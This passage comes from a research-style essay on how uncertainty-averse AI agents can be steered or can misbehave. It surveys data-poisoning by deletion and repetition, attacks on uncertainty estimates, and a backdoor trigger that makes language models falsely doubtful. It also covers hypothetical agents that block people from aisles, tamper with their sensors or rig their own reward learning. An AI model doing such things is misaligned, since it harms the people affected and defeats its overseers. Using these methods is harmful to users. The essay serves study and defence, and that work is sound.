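The effect largely vanished on most of the halfcheetah data. Every halfcheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. On the medium-skill data, agents trained with false rewards did about as well as imitation. They did much worse on the mixture of medium and expert data, because it contains full-length runs of very different quality and the false reward favoured the poor ones. On expert-only data, ATAC scored 93.1 even with negated rewards.

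Diverse data weakened the effect too. The hopper dataset in the table's second row comes from many different policies, so the agent can stay within it in many ways, and the reward has more influence over which one it picks. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt when no good reward is available, contrary to the common belief that wider coverage is better. Narrow coverage therefore gives more control to someone who wants to steer the agent through its data.

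Two features of the experiment make its scores weaker evidence than they appear. First, for each dataset and each type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the algorithm and kept the one that scored best by the true reward. Someone who had only false rewards couldn't do this. Second, removing the falls from the data hurt some algorithms even when the rewards were true. On data from a simulated walking robot, CQL scored 81.4 with the original records. Once the falls were removed, it scored 2.0 with zero rewards and 2.1 with the true rewards, so the false reward was probably not the main cause of the drop. The removal had little effect on ATAC and PSPI.

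The decision transformer isn't designed to be pessimistic, yet it scored between 62 and 64 on the medium-skill hopper data with every reward. So an agent's score can stay nearly the same across different rewards for reasons other than pessimism. Pessimism better explains why ATAC and PSPI did so much better than the runs they learned from.

### Protection and control from the same mechanism

These results support the first position as well as the second. An attacker who corrupts every reward in a well-chosen dataset may achieve nothing. This protection isn't general, since *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier proofs that changing a small part of the rewards or transitions can completely control what an offline system learns. And whenever an agent does well despite a false reward, its data have determined its behavior,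 and different data could have made it behave differently.

Li and colleagues warn that badly biased data can keep an agent from learning the right behaviour even when its reward is correct. They also say that an agent may pick up social biases, such as racial or gender bias, from its data, and that relabelling the records with a different reward won't easily correct them. Their experiments focus on helpful biases, so they infer the warning from the mechanism.

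They also propose using the mechanism to nudge agents towards good behaviour, with an imperfect reward and "purposely biased data coverage". In one experiment, they took 16 datasets from a benchmark of simulated safety tasks, removed every record in which the agent did something unsafe, and ran ATAC and PSPI without any changes for safety. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on about half the datasets, as did the best specialised safety methods. The deleted records were all true, and a manipulator could use the same procedure to remove every record of an action that the users want.

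Designers may also create a harmful bias by accident. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023) observes that real datasets are often lopsided because exploring is difficult or unsafe, and that most existing offline algorithms did poorly on such data. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023), Hong, Kumar and colleagues studied datasets made up mostly of poor but truthful runs, the closest experimental parallel to flooding an agent with honest records of C. Leading algorithms did not do much better than the average run, even though the data included much better ones.

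This is because many of these algorithms subtract a penalty for the distance between the agent's actions and the recorded ones, and every record counts equally. Suppose an agent choosing a steering angle has 90 poor records at 0 degrees and 10 good ones at 10 degrees. If the penalty is the squared distance, it is lowest at the average angle, 1 degree. A heavy penalty will keep the agent close to that angle even if 10 degrees would earn more reward.

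In tests on 72 unbalanced datasets, Hong and colleagues improved results by giving more weight to records that a better policy would have produced, so that the agent had to stay close only to the good part of its data. This method should also work against honest flooding, but it can't recover a good action that somebody has deleted. Because it uses the recorded rewards to decide which records are good, it presumably gives up some of the protection against false rewards that Li and colleagues found.

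### Moving a belief by deleting and repeating observations

The experiments with false rewards and unbalanced data had no opponent trying to produce a particular result. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who has a precise aim and may only delete or repeat true observations. The target is a statistician or program that uses Bayes' rule to update a prior to a posterior. If observation i has weight wᵢ, then

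posterior ∝ prior × p(x₁)^w₁ × p(x₂)^w₂ × …

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of the observation under a given hypothesis. A weight of 0 means that the attacker has deleted the observation, 1 means that it is unchanged, and 2 means that it appears twice.

The attacker first specifies the posterior they want the victim to reach. An optimisation program then searches for the weights that bring the actual posterior closest to it, within a limit on the total number of changes. Carreau and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the weights could be fractional, the problem would have no false optima to get stuck in, but they must be whole numbers, which makes it harder, and the methods find only approximate solutions.

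In a simulation with 100 data points, the attacker wanted the victim to believe that a slope of about 0.3 was zero. Twenty changes produced a posterior that overlapped heavily with the target, and 30 made its average almost identical to the target's. Carreau and colleagues then used real data on 404 houses in Boston. With 30 changes, the estimated effect of an extra room on the price fell from 3.2 to 0.8, and most other estimates barely changed. The changes mostly removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few.

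Their most dramatic result comes from a trial of microcredit for 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original analysis estimated that the loans changed profits by −4.71, with a 95 percent interval that included zero. Twenty deletions and repetitions, about 0.12 percent of the data, changed the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who expands a programme only when the whole interval is above zero would now expand this one.

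That policymaker follows a pessimistic rule by basing the decision on a low estimate of the benefit. But the attack would also have fooled someone who looked only at the average, probably after fewer changes, because the average passes zero before the bottom of the interval does. The microcredit case therefore shows that true records can mislead a cautious decision-maker, but it gives no reason to think that caution made the attack easier.

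Another of their experiments bears more directly on cautious agents. The attacker tried to change the victim's uncertainty about the slope without changing the estimate itself. Making 25 changes to the 100 points doubled the standard deviation of the victim's belief, and making 40 nearly tripled it. Lowering the uncertainty was harder. With 35 or more changes, the standard deviation fell by only about a quarter, and the estimate drifted. If this pattern holds more widely, it is easier to make a cautious agent avoid an action than to make it falsely confident in one. An attacker who wants the agent to pick C may still succeed by making it avoid every other option.

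The attacker in this study has the data and knows the form of the victim's statistical model, but can guess the prior instead of knowing it. In the housing example, attacks designed for the wrong prior worked about as well as those designed for the right one. The victim also doesn't suspect that anyone has interfered. Even with these advantages for the attacker, some victims were hard to move. Data with little random noise contain few outliers, and deleting or repeating such data had very little effect. A confident prior also helped the victim resist. When the victim began with a strong belief that the effect of an extra room was about 3, the same number of changes lowered the estimate only to about 1.5.

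Removing duplicates would stop part of the attack, but real datasets often contain legitimate ones. Carreau and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead rely on deletion alone, which is much harder to detect.

### Attacks on coverage

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reduces the data's coverage. A standard measure of poor coverage is how many times more often a policy would visit a situation than it appears in the data. If the worst such ratio is C, the ratio over a sequence of l steps can grow as large as C^l, so a ratio of 2 at each step could become 32 over five steps. The known upper limit on the agent's error grows with it. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for short sequences of behaviour that were already rare in the data and altered them slightly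 to resemble common ones. In driving data, for example, turning is much rarer than going straight, but a car needs to turn to be useful.

Altering 1 percent of the data, with each value changing by at most about 5 percent, cut the agents' average reward by 83 percent across three robot tasks and a driving task. The cut was 90 percent when the attacker used a trained agent to help identify the rare sequences. Deleting the rare sequences did less damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that altering them worked better because it also distorted the common patterns. The main result therefore depends on false records. The attack also aims only to make the agent fail, which is easier than making it do something specific.

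Deletion has also become a concern because data contributors can openly request it. *UBA-ORL* (2026) examines a contributor who plants a weakness, then makes it more harmful through a valid request to delete some of their own data.

### What caution adds

One objection is that every learner, cautious or not, depends on its data, and the evidence gives this some support. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, plain imitation and the pessimistic algorithm CQL each lost 86 percent of their reward on the same walking task. The systems attacked in Carreau and colleagues' study had no special aversion to uncertainty. Neither study therefore shows that caution makes an agent easier to steer.

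Unlike other agents, a cautious agent scores an action partly on how much data it has about that action, separately from what the data show. In the example with A, B and C, only the number of records changed, and the averages stayed the same. This changed the cautious agent's choice but not that of the agent without the penalty. A check for false records or inaccurate averages would find nothing wrong.

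A cautious agent also doesn't correct the error by itself. Agents that can gather new data often do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty. After the deletions in the example, such an agent would give A a score of about 1.38, well above B and C. It would try A, and the new records would start to replace the deleted ones. The cautious agent keeps choosing C. If its designers retrain it on its own experience, C's score will climb towards 0.45 while A and B stay at 0.22 and 0.24. Six new records of A would raise its score above C's if A's average held at 0.8, but somebody else would have to collect them.

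## The case that a cautious agent will make its surroundings more predictable

A cautious agent can lower its uncertainty without anyone else's help. If it is penalized for being unsure, it benefits from reducing that penalty, which it can do by learning, by simplifying the world or by tampering with its own uncertainty estimate. Its users would normally want it to learn, but an agent that compares plans only by their scores will use whichever method takes the least effort.

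The third position, that caution can cause trouble without any attacker, is based on this argument. The argument applies to agents that plan ahead and count future penalties as well as present ones. It doesn't apply to the agent that makes a single choice between A, B and C, because that agent has no later penalties to reduce. It may apply to offline agents in tasks with many steps, because they subtract the penalty at every step.

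### What lower uncertainty is worth

Consider again the warehouse robot whose records all come from empty aisles. Suppose people now walk through the aisles, and the robot pays an average penalty of 0.3 per step. If it blocked the entrances, the penalty would fall to 0.1. The robot discounts the future by a factor of 0.95, so a unit of reward one step from now is worth 0.95 units today. Saving 0.2 on every step for ever is then worth

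0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4

units of reward. If the robot could block the entrances at once, it would do so at any cost below 4. It would also accept doing its real job worse, as long as it lost less than 0.2 of task reward per step.

Blocking the entrances takes time, however, and the robot has little experience of it. Suppose the penalty is 0.9 per step while the work lasts. If the work takes k steps, the net gain over leaving the warehouse alone is

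4 × 0.95^k − 12 × (1 − 0.95^k)

The first term is the saving, which starts only after k steps. The second is the extra 0.6 per step that the robot incurs until then. The result is +0.38 for five steps and −0.24 for six, so the robot would carry out a five-step change but not a six-step one.

The robot's aversion to uncertainty gives it a reason to simplify the warehouse, but it also discourages the robot from starting if the work of simplifying is unfamiliar. Anyone who makes that work more familiar to the robot can lead it to start.

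| Penalty per step during the work | Longest change that pays | Net gain from a six-step change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 steps | −0.24 |
| 0.7 | 7 steps | +0.82 |
| 0.5 | 13 steps | +1.88 |
| 0.3 | any length | +2.94 |

This could happen without anyone intending it. A worker who lets the robot practise moving barriers for an unrelated job would lower the penalty in the first column, and that might be enough to make the robot shut people out.

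Doubling the weight of every penalty makes the robot more cautious, but it doubles both terms of the formula, so the five-step change is still worth making and the six-step one still isn't. The robot also becomes willing to give up 0.4 of task reward per step instead of 0.2. Cohen and Hutter's worst-case agent is an exception because, if it is pessimistic enough, an unprecedented change has no value to it. Researchers have studied surprise-minimising agents and recommender systems to find out whether trained systems actually make such trades.

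### When learning is cheaper

The calculation assumes that the penalty stays at 0.3 unless the robot changes the warehouse, but the penalty will fall anyway if the robot keeps learning. If the penalty is again 1/√n and every ordinary step among people adds one record, a penalty of 0.3 corresponds to about 11 records, and it will fall to 0.1 about 89 steps later without any barriers. If the robot foresees this, and the penalty never goes below 0.1 either way, blocking the entrances instantly is worth about 2.1 instead of 4. At a penalty of 0.9 per step, the work is now worthwhile if it takes two steps but not if it takes three.

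Learning is therefore easier than changing the surroundings when ordinary work supplies the missing records and the surroundings stay the same for long enough. It is harder when the records can come only from dangerous trials, or when things change faster than the agent can learn them, as people's habits may. Learning also fails when the uncertainty estimate wrongly counts chance as ignorance. Watching a fair die will not make it predictable, so an agent penalized for the die's randomness can avoid the penalty only by getting rid of the die.

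Some systems stop learning after training, so their uncertainty estimate for any given situation never changes. An agent with a fixed estimate can seek out situations that are already familiar, but it can't make new ones familiar. The robot could still gain by clearing the aisles, because its records cover empty aisles. But it would gain nothing by rearranging the shelves into a perfectly regular new pattern, even one that was easy to predict, because its uncertainty estimate for that pattern would stay high. A fixed estimate therefore draws the agent towards whatever its records contain, which lets whoever chose the records determine what it moves towards. A fixed estimate also has a drawback, because the robot will still receive the full penalty for a harmless novelty after encountering it a thousand times.

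### Agents that steer their own learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a related incentive mathematically. The agent in the paper doesn't know its reward function and learns it from people while trying to maximise it. The agent isn't penalised for uncertainty, but what it learns affects its score, so it has a reason to influence what it learns.

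The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 units of reward if the child adopts it, while medicine is worth 1. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it knows about its parents.

| What the child knows | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | uninfluenceable |
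| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the reward function and the agent only finds out what those facts are. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a history h must have the form

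P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ, and P(R | μ) doesn't depend on what the agent does. A process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, which is that the expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In the second row of the table, the child can't push the answer towards banking. Its choice of parent still decides its career whenever the parents disagree.

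Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and rewards it for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, which means it will be rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

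Riggable processes allow worse behaviour. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by one, whichever career it ends up with. The child in the third row still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have scored higher by either career's standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

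They also trained simulated robots on a small grid with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. When both parents would have said doctor, the robot never asked. It stayed officially undecided and took the money, scoring 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct reward. When the mother would have said banker, the robot asked her even though it could predict her answer, because the rules counted only answers it had received. Asking reduced its score by 0.4. The second case resembles an uncertainty penalty that shrinks only when the system logs an observation, even an uninformative one.

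An uncertainty penalty creates an incentive that unriggability doesn't remove. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a shelf is full. If it looks, its belief will move to 0 or 100 percent, and the average of the two is still 50. The robot can't expect looking to shift its belief in either direction, but it can be sure that looking will remove its uncertainty. The incentive is harmless here because the shelf is already full or empty. But if the robot is uncertain whether anyone will be in an aisle at noon, it can remove that uncertainty either by waiting to see or by locking the door.

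Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy based on a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever goal somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write the goal itself. If the instruction refers instead to the goal that people would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Freezing the uncertainty estimate gives similar protection because the agent can't change what counts as familiar, though it can still choose which situations to enter. Preventing rigging also conflicts with human control, since Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

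### Tampering with the measurement

An agent might also interfere with its own instruments rather than the warehouse. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) connects this behavior, known as wireheading, to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's example is an agent that short-circuits its reward signal. An uncertainty estimate also becomes a target once designers subtract it from the reward.

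Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. They asked how four idealised agents would use it. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the highest reward at every step. If it would otherwise earn half the maximum reward on average, it would do this by the time it was two-thirds sure the box existed.

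The two other agents most relevant to caution treat the box in opposite ways. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. Once it is fairly confident that the box exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and so stops observing the real world. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau support these results with informal arguments, and no computer could run their idealised agents, but the contrast between the two agents doesn't seem to depend on these idealisations.

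A cautious agent could resemble either of the two, depending on what its uncertainty estimate measures. If several models predict the next observation and the agent is penalized when they disagree, a box that always shows a blank screen will soon bring the penalty close to zero. If the estimate measures ignorance about the warehouse itself, the blank screen won't lower the penalty. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* similarly proposes computing an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of its raw inputs. Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. This reply is less reassuring for a cautious agent, because its penalty matters most where its model is poor.

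An agent's incentive to tamper with its uncertainty estimator also depends on which version of the estimator it uses to evaluate plans. If it uses the current version, it would gain nothing by replacing it, because the current version would still mark unfamiliar situations as unfamiliar. It may gain a great deal if it instead predicts what the estimator's output will be after the tampering. Training can lead to tampering even if the agent doesn't plan ahead, by reinforcing whatever behavior happened to lower the estimated uncertainty.

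Tampering may give an agent a reason to control its surroundings. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose own code the environment can alter. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might then look for a safe place to use its delusion box, and that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

### The dark-room problem

Cognitive scientists have debated a similar question about brains. Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and colleagues developed, treats perception and action as ways of minimising free energy, a quantity that is never lower than surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the obvious objection that if animals minimised surprise, they would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, which they don't.

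Hunger doesn't answer the objection that an agent concerned only with prediction would stay in a dark room, because such an agent has no reason to prevent a death it foresees. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that hunger there is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

One reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", since most agents don't expect to be shut in a dark room and would find it very surprising. If a model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to being in such a room, each moment there produces about ten bits of surprise, even if nothing happens, compared with one bit for a coin toss. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*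 (2018) adds that a bat might expect to be in a dark room.

The reply works only if the agent keeps the expectation that drives it out of the room, despite contrary evidence. An agent that learns normally would come to expect darkness after a few days, and its surprise would fall. As Sun and Firestone point out, an agent can always remove a mismatch between prediction and world by changing the prediction, which is often easier. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes such fixed expectations as an optimism bias, through which the model treats preferred sensations as more likely, and in practice this gives the agent a goal.

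A second reply is that a far-sighted agent will explore. For future actions, active inference uses a quantity called expected free energy, which in one common form is

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Expected free energy is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. The same quantity can also be written with an explicit reward for information. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent minimising expected free energy will leave a dark, predictable room, accepting more prediction error now to have less later. They say the information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics and did not have to be added separately.

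Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, three of the reply's four authors, had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). They found that expected free energy is not simply free energy extended into the future, and that what they regard as the natural extension discourages exploration. They then constructed a different objective that does reward gaining information, based on the divergence between predicted and desired futures. So a designer can build an agent that leaves the room, but minimising future surprise isn't enough to make it leave.

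Even with the information term, these agents still somewhat prefer predictable surroundings. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) shows that expected free energy matches pure information-seeking only in special cases, and otherwise favours observations that are both informative and predictable. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues compare the effect of the ambiguity term to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where you can see. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) finds that one widely used version of the information term can fail to promote exploration when the agent's prior beliefs about the world differ from its predictions for a plan.

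Cautious agents use some of the same measurements as curious ones, but for the opposite purpose. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) uses disagreement among several models as a proxy for the information an action would bring, so its agent seeks out disagreement. A cautious agent's objective penalizes the same disagreement. Adding a curiosity bonus to a cautious agent could therefore cancel its caution. The bonus and the penalty sum to zero if both use the same number with the same weight.

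### Moving the problem into the preferences

The replies to the dark-room problem depend heavily on what the agent prefers. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, show this by deriving what happens when an agent's preferences are simply its own predictions. In their model, the expected free energy of an action then equals

KL(prediction given the action, prediction averaged over all actions)

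This quantity is the information that knowing the action would add about what comes next. To minimise it, the agent chooses whatever it would have expected anyway. Suppose the agent stays in a dark room 90 percent of the time and leaves 10 percent of the time, and each action always has the same result. Staying then scores 0.11 and leaving scores 2.30, so the agent stays. If it comes to stay 99 percent of the time, the scores move further apart, to 0.01 and 4.61.

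Pazem and colleagues recognise this as the dark-room problem and solve it by reversing the sign of one parameter, which makes the agent favour actions with high scores. When the agent has an actual task, they give it an explicit target. Both solutions work, but the designer has to supply them. This may be easy to overlook because, as *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out, researchers often use the same symbol for what an agent prefers to observe and what its model predicts it will observe.

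The choice of preferences also affects how much an agent learns. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that researchers have given this choice hardly any attention. They trained agents to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. With a firm intermediate goal for every step, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final goal failed more often, but they found all six shortest routes and learned more about how the grid worked. The agents with intermediate goals therefore had less knowledge to use if somebody blocked their route.

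Sun and Firestone made a broader objection in a second article, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip, a thermostat and everything else the body expects, and doubt that anyone would want to stay there. A defender could add expectations of seeing friends and going on hikes, but this would reintroduce ordinary desires and call them expectations. Predictions and desires can also conflict. A person who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to prevent it, whereas an agent that always acts to fulfil its predictions would drink too much.

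The active-inference reply therefore looks incomplete as an account of the human mind. It explains how an agent with suitable preferences could leave the room, but not where all of those preferences come from. Engineers have an easier task because they can specify the preferences themselves. Most cautious AI systems already have a task reward, which gives them a reason to act even when doing nothing would be more predictable. A designer can also make that reward large enough to outweigh any penalty the agent would avoid by doing nothing.

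That doesn't help when the reward omits something people care about. If the warehouse robot earns reward only for moving parcels, it loses no reward by shutting people out, and it saves 0.2 per step. A large reward for parcels won't change this, because the robot can collect it with the doors closed. The designers would have to anticipate the problem and include people's access to the aisles in the reward. Caution was attractive partly because it seemed to spare designers from having to list everything people care about.

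An agent could learn its preferences instead. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggest that people learn many of theirs. In their account, a prediction becomes a goal when the brain holds it with high confidence. Some of these predictions are innate, while the brain becomes confident in others through repetition, as with habits, or by learning from parents and peers. If an AI system acquired goals this way, anyone who controlled what it repeated or whom it learned from could influence those goals.

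## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up when someone attacks them

Caution protects an agent only if its uncertainty estimate rises when it enters a situation it doesn't understand. An attacker can remove this protection by keeping the estimate low without teaching the agent anything. If the attacker can raise the estimate instead, the agent may freeze, abstain or hand over to a person in situations it understands well.

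Either attack can steer an agent that ranks its options. In the original example, actions A, B and C scored 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25, so the agent picked B. If someone lowers A's penalty from 0.5 to 0.3, A's score rises to 0.5 and the agent switches to A. Raising B's penalty from 0.1 to 0.25 also makes the agent switch to A, because B's score drops to 0.25. Adding the same amount to every penalty would not change this agent's choice, but it could make an agent that stops whenever a penalty exceeds a threshold stop everywhere.

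### False confidence and false doubt

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, expressed both attacks as a single problem. The attacker makes a small change δ to an input x, such as a photograph, and looks for the change that

minimises γ × U(x + δ), with the size of δ below ε

where U is the uncertainty estimate and ε is the largest change the attacker can make. Setting γ to 1 gives a false-confidence attack, and setting it to −1 gives a false-doubt attack. The attacker doesn't care whether the prediction itself is right.

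One of their examples is software that counts a crowd for the police and reports how reliable the count is. In bad light it may count too few people, and a false-confidence attack would hide the problem. A false-doubt attack on software that outlines tumours would make doctors spend time on scans that need no extra attention.

An uncertainty estimate has no correct value to compare it with, so it is hard to say what makes one wrong. Ledda and colleagues judge estimates by whether high uncertainty goes with mistakes, so an attack succeeds if it breaks that correlation.

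Researchers had hoped that uncertainty would expose attacks, since a manipulated image should look strange to the system. Ledda and colleagues describe one uncertainty-based detector that rejected 96 percent of manipulated images and only 1 percent of ordinary ones. Other researchers then designed manipulated images that also kept the uncertainty low. These got past the detector 98 percent of the time, although the images had to be changed much more.

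Ledda and colleagues tested false-confidence attacks on networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most effective attack pushed the network further towards the answer it already favoured, so the network's accuracy did not fall. The least robust method of estimating uncertainty was an ensemble of networks, whose measured disagreement dropped to about one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth for a method that randomly switches off parts of a single network.

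This result matters for cautious agents because many of them, like some systems that combine several reward models, use disagreement as their penalty. Ledda and colleagues also tested a mix of 600 pictures from familiar categories and 900 from a different dataset. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates separated the two groups adequately. Under a strong enough attack, the system began to reject the familiar pictures before the unfamiliar ones, so a system that asks for help when unsure would have asked about the wrong cases.

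The ensemble had only five members, and Ledda and colleagues think a larger one might hold up better. Their attacker also had full access to the networks. Later studies nevertheless report similar results. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Three standard attacks, which changed each colour value by at most 1 in 255, lowered both its accuracy and its uncertainty on most of 16 datasets. Attacks meant only to cause wrong answers may therefore also make a model falsely confident.

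Averaging over many plausible models does not solve the problem either, at least in the approximate form practical for neural networks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a Bayesian neural network trained to read handwritten digits. Small changes to the images shifted the network's uncertainty so much that it no longer reliably indicated whether an image showed a digit at all.

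### Whether adversarial training helps

The best-known defence against manipulated inputs is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked whether this method, designed to protect the model's answers, also protects its uncertainty estimate.

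They give theoretical reasons to expect that it does. When there are two possible answers, uncertainty is highest when each has a probability of 50 percent, which is also where the predicted answer flips. So a model whose answers are hard to flip is also hard to make completely unsure.

For false confidence, the argument is that adversarial training makes a model less confident to begin with. If the true probability of an answer is z, and an attacker can shift the model's output by β, the best output for the model to give is

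z − β × (2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 0.82. An attacker who wants the model to report 0.99 must raise its confidence further than if it had started at 0.9. But the model is also underconfident when nobody is attacking it, so a cautious system with a fixed threshold would ask for help more often than necessary.

Ledda and colleagues then tested 23 adversarially trained image models. For each image, they searched for the changes that raised and lowered the model's uncertainty most, and measured the gap between the two results. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly. The average gap was between 15 and 40 percent of the full range for models with ten categories, excluding one model whose result they considered unreliable, and between 20 and 33 percent for models with a thousand. An attacker could therefore still change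 the estimate considerably, but only within part of its range.

They also added pictures from new categories and attacked them to make them look familiar. Before the attack, all six models in this test gave a random new picture a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one 82 to 84 percent of the time. The attack reduced this to between 64 and 68 percent for five models and to 35 percent, which is worse than chance, for the sixth. The sixth model's accuracy under ordinary attacks was 64 percent, only slightly below the 66 to 71 percent of the others, so a model that protects its answers well can still give unreliable uncertainty estimates.

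These results rely on entropy, which mainly captures uncertainty due to chance, whereas a cautious agent is supposed to respond to its own ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that adversarially trained models with a proper measure of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find. Their theory also assumes two possible answers and unlimited data.

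Other tests of adversarial training are less favourable. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at entropy did more damage to an adversarially trained model than its resistance to standard attacks would suggest. The attacks seemed to exploit the model's poor calibration, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that an attack cut the accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network from 85 to 54 percent. The probability that the network was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one fell from 87 to 78 percent. Its confidence was still informative, but a confidence threshold chosen under normal conditions would no longer have given the same protection. The error rate among the answers the network kept, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose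 from about 3 to 24 percent, partly because more of its answers were wrong overall.

An attack can also combine false confidence with false doubt. Ledda and colleagues describe one, proposed by Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv in 2021, that makes a model more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right. The model's answers stay the same, so users have little reason to suspect anything. However, the attacker needs to know the right answers, which restricts where the attack is possible.

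### A backdoor that creates doubt

All these attacks change the inputs to a trained system. Someone who can influence training may be able to plant the false estimate in the system itself. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty is Fragile* with a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger the attacker chose.

They further trained four openly available language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions contained the trigger, which was a short piece of text, a small change of wording or a Shakespearean style, depending on the version. On these questions, the training pushed the model to spread its probability evenly over the six options while still ranking its original answer first. A model that had given its answer 95 percent might then give it 20 percent and each of the others 16 percent, so the change would not show in its answers alone.

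With the short text as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 100 percent of test questions for three of the models and on 97.2 percent for the fourth. The test questions came from a different task than the training questions. Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on one model, Mistral-7B. Training the model on another 2,000 clean questions did not change the attack's success rate. Deleting suspicious words from the questions reduced the rate to 98 percent, and removing a fifth of the model's weights reduced it to 76.8 percent.

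Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty, however small, as a success. They used two measures and reported the lower success rate. Random variation alone could produce a rise on up to half the questions, so the attack's 57.2 percent success rate against Mistral-7B on medical exam questions is weak evidence that the backdoor carried over to them. The attack did have high success rates against the other three models on those questions. All the tests used multiple-choice questions, and Zeng and colleagues say that such attacks are much harder to define for free text, where varied output may be a sign of creativity.

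The experiment planted only false doubt, so it doesn't show that a backdoor can make a language model falsely confident. But false doubt could be enough to exploit a system that hands over to a person when unsure, because the attacker could decide when it hands over. In the earlier example of Cohen and Hutter's agent, an intruder gained this power by opening a valve, which made the agent hand over to its mentor. An attacker could also use the trigger to flood the people who handle difficult cases. Other kinds of attack can make language-model agents over-restrictive too.

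### Doubt as an excuse for refusing people

The attacker may also be the system's owner. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) consider a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model's predictions uncertain for these people. As a precaution, uncertain cases go to a long review with demanding requirements, and many of the applicants give up. A regulator who counts rejections sees nothing unusual, and the lender can say it was being careful.

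Rabanser and colleagues call their version of this attack Mirage. The owner trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, the owner trains it towards a nearly even spread of probability that still slightly favours the correct answer:

confidence in the correct answer = ε + (1 − ε)/C

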